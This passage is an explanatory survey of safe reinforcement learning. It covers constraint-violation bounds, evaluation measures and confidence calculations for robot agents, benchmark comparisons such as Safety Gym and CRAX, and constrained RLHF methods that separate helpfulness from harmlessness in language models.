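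None of these bounds limits the number of accidents during training. Fei and colleagues' algorithms explore by adding a bonus to the estimated value of uncertain actions, even when the aim is a cautious policy. The bonus grows with |β|, so an agent meant to end up very cautious explores more boldly during training. This is acceptable in a simulator but could destroy a physical robot.

### Staying within a limit while learning

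For constrained problems, theorists bound the total violation as well as the regret. An episode's violation is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Many algorithms guarantee that both totals grow no faster than roughly √K over K episodes. Increasing the number of episodes from 10,000 to a million then raises the bound on total violation tenfold but reduces the bound on average violation per episode to a tenth.

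Some of these bounds let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. A robot that alternates between one trip on Short and three on Middle has a total violation of zero under a 2 percent limit. If only the excesses count, the total grows by 0.03 every four trips indefinitely.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can, with high probability, avoid violations entirely and keep its regret to about √K if it knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the agent can keep the total violation below a fixed amount that does not grow with K.

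The routes show why the agent needs both the known policy and the gap between its cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 2 percent. If the robot knows nothing about the routes, its first choice may be Short, which breaks the limit. Now suppose it knows that Middle has a fall rate of 1 percent. It has to allow for the possibility that Short always ends in a fall, so it can take Short on a fraction x of trips only if

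0.01(1 − x) + x ≤ 0.02

This allows the robot to use Short on about one trip in 99. After using Short 100 times and falling five times, the robot can be 95 percent confident that Short's fall rate is below about 10 percent, and it can then use Short on 11 percent of its trips. As its upper estimate of the fall rate approaches the true 5 percent, that share approaches 25 percent, the best mixture under this limit.

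If Middle's fall rate were 1.9 percent, the robot could start by trying Short only once in 981 trips, so learning would take about ten times as long. At exactly 2 percent, it could never try Short at all. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) find the same dependence in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*. Their algorithm never breaks the limit, with high probability, and its regret is at most about

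H^2.5 × S√(AK) / (limit − cost of the known safe policy)

Halving the gap doubles the bound, so a designer can speed up learning by starting from a safer policy, even one that earns less. Long never ends in a fall, so a robot that starts from Long can try Short on one trip in 50, about twice as often as one that starts from Middle.

"Zero violation" in these theorems means that each policy's expected cost stays within the limit, so accidents can still happen. A robot whose risk of falling stays exactly at a limit of 2 percent per trip throughout training still falls about 20 times in 1,000 trips.

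## Testing an agent for both return and violations

A test should report return and violations separately, because an agent can earn a high return by taking risks or avoid every accident by doing nothing. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends three measures: the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. Later experiments give good reasons to also report the cost of the worst runs and the spread between training runs.

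| What to report | What it tells the designer |
|---|---|
| Average return of the final policy | How well the agent does its task |
| Violation rate and average cost of the final policy | Whether the agent meets its limit |
| Total cost or violation during training | How much damage the agent would do if it learned outside a simulator |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | How bad the bad runs are |
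| Spread across random seeds | How much the result depends on luck in training |

A random seed determines the chance events in one training run, so training with ten seeds gives ten different agents.

Two common measures of violations during training are the average cost and the average excess over the limit. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, and the agent's cost is 50 in the first third of training and 20 afterwards. Ray and colleagues average the full cost, which gives 30, or 20 percent above the limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count only the excess over the limit, which averages 8.3, a third of the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that a cost below the limit is still harm, but they concede that their measure can't distinguish a steady cost from one that swings widely around the same average.

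### Why one score is not enough

If the operator allows at most a 2 percent chance of a fall, Short breaks that limit, but a score of return minus 10 times the chance of a fall still ranks it above Middle. Readers can't work out the fall rate from the score alone.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its limit on safety violations below every agent that stays within it. Among agents within the limit, one ranks above another only if it has a higher return or fewer violations during training, and is no worse on the other measure.

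Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that all its constrained methods kept their average cost within the cost limit on tasks where a robot must run without breaking a speed limit. One method's cost averaged 0.98 times the cost limit over six robots but was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid robot.

The cost signal may combine different kinds of harm. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot touches a fragile vase or a moving object. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, includes an analysis of violations for each constraint, so a designer can see which constraints an agent breaks.

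### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent falls with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a fall rate of p at 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent. With no falls in 300 episodes, the tester can rule out any rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percent. A good approximation is 3/n. The test has to be longer if it allows some falls:

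| Fall rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no falls | With one fall | With two falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The tester must choose the length of the test and the permitted number of falls before the test starts. A tester who keeps adding episodes until the agent passes will approve unsafe agents more than 5 percent of the time.

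A short test also fails many safe agents, such as a robot on Middle, which usually falls at least once in 149 trips. A test of 1,000 trips that allows up to 12 falls is fairer. An agent with a true fall rate of 2 percent passes about 4 percent of the time, while a robot on Middle passes about 79 percent of the time.

Choosing the best of several agents also weakens the evidence of its safety. If ten agents each fall on 2 percent of trips on average, and each makes 149 trips, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them never falls. The tester should run the chosen agent through a new test before trusting the result.

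These figures apply to one trained policy. To judge the training method, a tester has to train many agents. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous agent, three runs will all look safe 73 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 29 successful runs, far more than researchers usually do. Testers also learn little about conditions that the test leaves out, however many episodes they run.

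### Standard test suites

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a shared set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas and obstacles. Combining these three tasks with three robots (the simple Point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) and two difficulty levels with hazards gives 18 tasks. The layout changes in every episode, so the agent can't memorize a safe path.

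Ray and colleagues counted the steps with an unsafe interaction in each 1,000-step episode and set a limit of 25 on the average count. Many later experiments use the same limit. It is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but much looser than a requirement that a robot never hit anyone.

Ray and colleagues trained every method with three seeds. PPO and TRPO are standard policy-gradient methods that restrict how far each update changes the policy. These are the averages over all 18 tasks, as a fraction of the result for PPO with no limit:

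| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with an adjustable weight | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjustable weight | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Agents trained with adjustable weights nearly met the limit but gave up most of the return, and with Doggo they earned almost nothing. Agents trained with constrained policy optimization broke the limit on nearly every task, although Achiam and colleagues had found in 2017 that this method kept violations close to the limit while adjustable weights often missed it. Ray and colleagues, who include Achiam, attribute the failure to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the learned failure predictor that had provided a safety margin in the earlier work.

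Safety-Gymnasium updated the suite in 2023, adding robots, speed limits and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms. On the 20 navigation tasks in their main table, PPO with an adjustable weight met the limit 14 times and constrained policy optimization met it 8 times. On the six speed-limit tasks, constrained policy optimization met the limit six times and PPO with an adjustable weight met it five times. The costs of constrained policy optimization also fluctuated less during training. The type of task therefore explains part of the disagreement.

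Differences in software explain another part. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of constrained policy optimization under the same limit. On the humanoid task, all three met the limit, but they earned 71, 36 and 5 percent of the return of unconstrained PPO. A difference that large could easily change which of two algorithms looks better.

### The largest recent comparison

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX, a suite that runs on graphics processors, which makes large comparisons practical. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium. They compared seven safe learning methods with ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. The limit was again 25. They trained each agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds and tested the final policy on 128 episodes.

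The table gives return and cost on three of the easiest-level tasks. The last column is the share of all 24 task and level combinations in which the average cost was below 25.

| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Humanoid Velocity | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 36.6 / 100 | 64.5 / 228 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 12% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 26.9 / 151 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 50% |
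| Adjustable weight | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 96% |
| Adjustable weight with PID control | 34.0 / 24.9 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 79% |
| P3O (penalty that grows after violations) | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (constrained updates) | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 228 / 3.1 | 83% |

The fixed penalty was too weak for Point Push and stricter than necessary for Humanoid Velocity, where the cost was 1 and the limit was 25. This is the scaling problem described earlier. Tomilin and colleagues used the same weight for every task, so their results aren't a fair test of fixed penalties in general. Spoor and colleagues tuned the fixed weight for each task and limit, and found that neither fixed nor adjustable weights were consistently better.

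FOCOPS earned almost as much return as unconstrained PPO on Point Push, with about a ninth of the safety cost, but it barely learned to move the humanoid. No method was best in every case. Among agents within the limit, P3O had the highest return in 8 of the 24 cases, FOCOPS in 6 and the plain adjustable weight in only 2.

Even these counts can mislead. An average cost of 25.1 counts as unsafe and 24.9 as safe, although the difference may be noise. P3O was counted as the winner on the hardest version of a task called Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. All the methods that met the limit there had essentially failed to learn the task.

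Final scores also don't show what happened during training. P3O learned faster than both adjustable-weight methods on five of the eight easiest tasks, but it had the most violations on every task except one. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the limit during training was larger than the limit itself. Adding PID control to the adjustable weight reduced violations on every task where either version had any. This supports Tomilin and colleagues' view that methods with similar final scores can differ greatly in how safely they learn.

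### How tuning and luck change the ranking

General training settings can matter more than the safety method. PPO has a setting called the clip, which limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip from 0.3 to 0.1, the adjustable-weight agent's return on Point Push rose from about 25 to 81, and its cost stayed at the limit. FOCOPS, which has no clip, had a return of about 50 in the same set of experiments. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 64.5 in the main comparison, with the clip at 0.3.

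Poor tuning therefore caused much of the apparent loss of return from safety on this task. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs the old ones with default settings can change how the methods rank. In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of tuning runs, and the researcher reports the settings tried for each.

The number of seeds also affects how precisely scores can be estimated. Tomilin and colleagues trained their agents with up to 20 seeds and measured how uncertain the final scores were. On average, the 95 percent confidence interval was ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Differences between methods in three-seed experiments, including those of Ray and colleagues, may therefore be partly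 due to chance.

The choice of limit also affects the result. Tomilin and colleagues trained the adjustable-weight agent with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return by much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. A designer has to test at several limits to see this trade-off.

The agents did worse when they had to learn from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, even unconstrained PPO learned no useful policy from images. On the other three, the constrained agents got lower returns and met the limit less reliably than agents that received exact measurements.

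### The worst tenth of runs

An average cost below the limit says little about the worst runs. To measure them, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, using 100 episodes for each trained policy and three or four training runs for each algorithm. The limit was 25:

| Method on PointGoal1 | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
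|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with an adjustable weight | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with an adjustable weight | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with an adjustable weight | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

SAC is another standard deep learning method. Only constrained policy optimization kept its average cost within the limit, and its return was very low. The other four exceeded the limit even on average, so the table is better evidence that they were unsafe than that their average costs made them look safe.

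Ji and colleagues had earlier measured an average cost of about 23 for TRPO with an adjustable weight on this task, half of what Tetteh and Fleming found. One possible reason is that Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness from each policy before testing it. An agent that learned to stay within the limit with some randomness in its actions may exceed it when it always takes its average action.

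Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger methods. They restricted the agent in states that looked unsafe, told it how much of its cost budget remained, adjusted the weight according to the worst recent episodes, and trained a critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs. None of them solved the problem on PointGoal1. As the penalty increased, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On a second navigation task, that average was between 200 and 420 for the two methods they repeated.

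An agent can earn nothing and still have such high costs because a robot that stops inside a dangerous area adds 1 to its cost for every step it stays there. A few bad episodes can therefore add a lot of cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the penalties may fail because the dangerous areas are in places the robot needs to cross.

The results were much better on running tasks with a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst tails, a critic that estimated the CVaR of the cost brought the worst tenth within the limit without a collapse in return. An ordinary adjustable weight trained with a stricter limit than the real one did the same. This gives some support to training with a safety margin, which Spoor and colleagues had raised as a question. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that an agent can control its worst runs when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

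Many researchers who train agents on tail risk don't fully test for it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a limit on the CVaR of the cost, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its Safety-Gymnasium tables report only average costs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) checks whether the learned CVaR matches the violations after training, but only with the simplest robot at an easy level. Even a direct test can miss a rare disaster, because the worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten episodes.

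### From simulators to physical robots

All these comparisons use simulated robots. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to complex real-world applications, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* leaves tests on real robots to future work. A low violation rate in a simulator therefore justifies, at most, beginning careful physical tests.

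Those tests are slow because ruling out a fall rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trips without a fall. At ten minutes per trip, that is 500 hours for one robot, and the designer has to start again if the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that physical systems trained with an adjustable weight often need separate safeguards during and after training.

### Language models with a reward and a cost

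Developers of language models face a similar trade-off, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may be harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, the reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness in proportions that nobody chose explicitly.

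*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Workers first label each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

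The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. For two responses y and z to the same prompt, the cost model estimates

P(y is more harmful than z) = 1/(1 + exp(C(z) − C(y)))

P(y is harmful) = 1/(1 + exp(−C(y)))

A cost of 0 marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. A response with a cost of 2 has an estimated 88 percent chance of being harmful.

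Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The designer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. An adjustable weight balances reward against cost, as it does for a robot.

This limit is weaker than it looks because costs can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, and the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is extremely harmful.

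Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and repeated the process three times. On their test prompts, human evaluators judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the final model. The evaluators also preferred the final model for helpfulness. But from the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that produced harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adjustable weight alone.

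To isolate the effect of the adjustable weight, Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − λC with seven fixed values of λ: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better balanced models, but these improved less than the model with the adjustable weight in comparisons judged by GPT-4. This is evidence for adjusting the weight, though a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

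The cost model is also imperfect. Its safety judgments matched the human labels about 96 percent of the time in the first round, but only 85 to 86 percent in the later ones. A language model can therefore satisfy the measured limit and still produce harmful responses that the cost model misses. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model responds. Their method covers only single responses, not longer conversations.

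### Stronger limits for language models

Later researchers have extended the method and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty and uses a different cost model trained directly on labelled examples. The paper criticizes the original cost model for giving one of two harmless responses a higher cost just because the other is safer. In two examples, the original model classifies safe responses as unsafe, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, while the new one gives them 0.05 and 0.35.

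The criticism is only partly fair. The safety labels in Dai and colleagues' training data push the costs of both harmless responses below 0, and the ranking only requires one cost to be lower than the other. Two examples are also too few to show how often the original model makes this mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses uncertainty in the measured cost. Its method, HC-RLHF, aims to keep the cost within the limit with a chosen probability. HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, which means it must keep the probability of returning an unacceptable solution below a set level and may return no solution if the evidence is too weak.

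To see what such a guarantee demands, suppose all costs lie between −1 and 1 and a tester measures them on 1,000 new responses. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of

2 × √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.077

The measured average must therefore be below about −0.077 for the tester to be 95 percent confident that the true average is no higher than 0. This margin protects against an unlucky sample, but not against errors in the cost model or prompts unlike those in the test. If the limit applies to the average cost, harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

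*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses that last problem. It compares the new model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's, and penalizes the new model where it produces high costs more often. If the new model exceeds every possible cost no more often than the reference does, its CVaR is no worse at any confidence level. In the earlier example, one response in ten has a cost of 10, so the model would fail this comparison with a reference that exceeds a cost of 5 only 1 percent of the time.

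However, the comparison is only as strict as the reference model. If the reference were Alpaca-7B, a new model could produce harmful responses more than half the time and still pass. A designer who needs to keep the harm rate below a specific level has to set a separate limit.

Another approach changes the reward objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR to train language models. It builds on earlier work that maximized the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. This gives very poor responses more weight, but a response can receive a low reward for being unhelpful rather than dangerous. To reduce the worst harms, the designer would need to apply CVaR to a cost model or use a reward that reliably penalizes harm.
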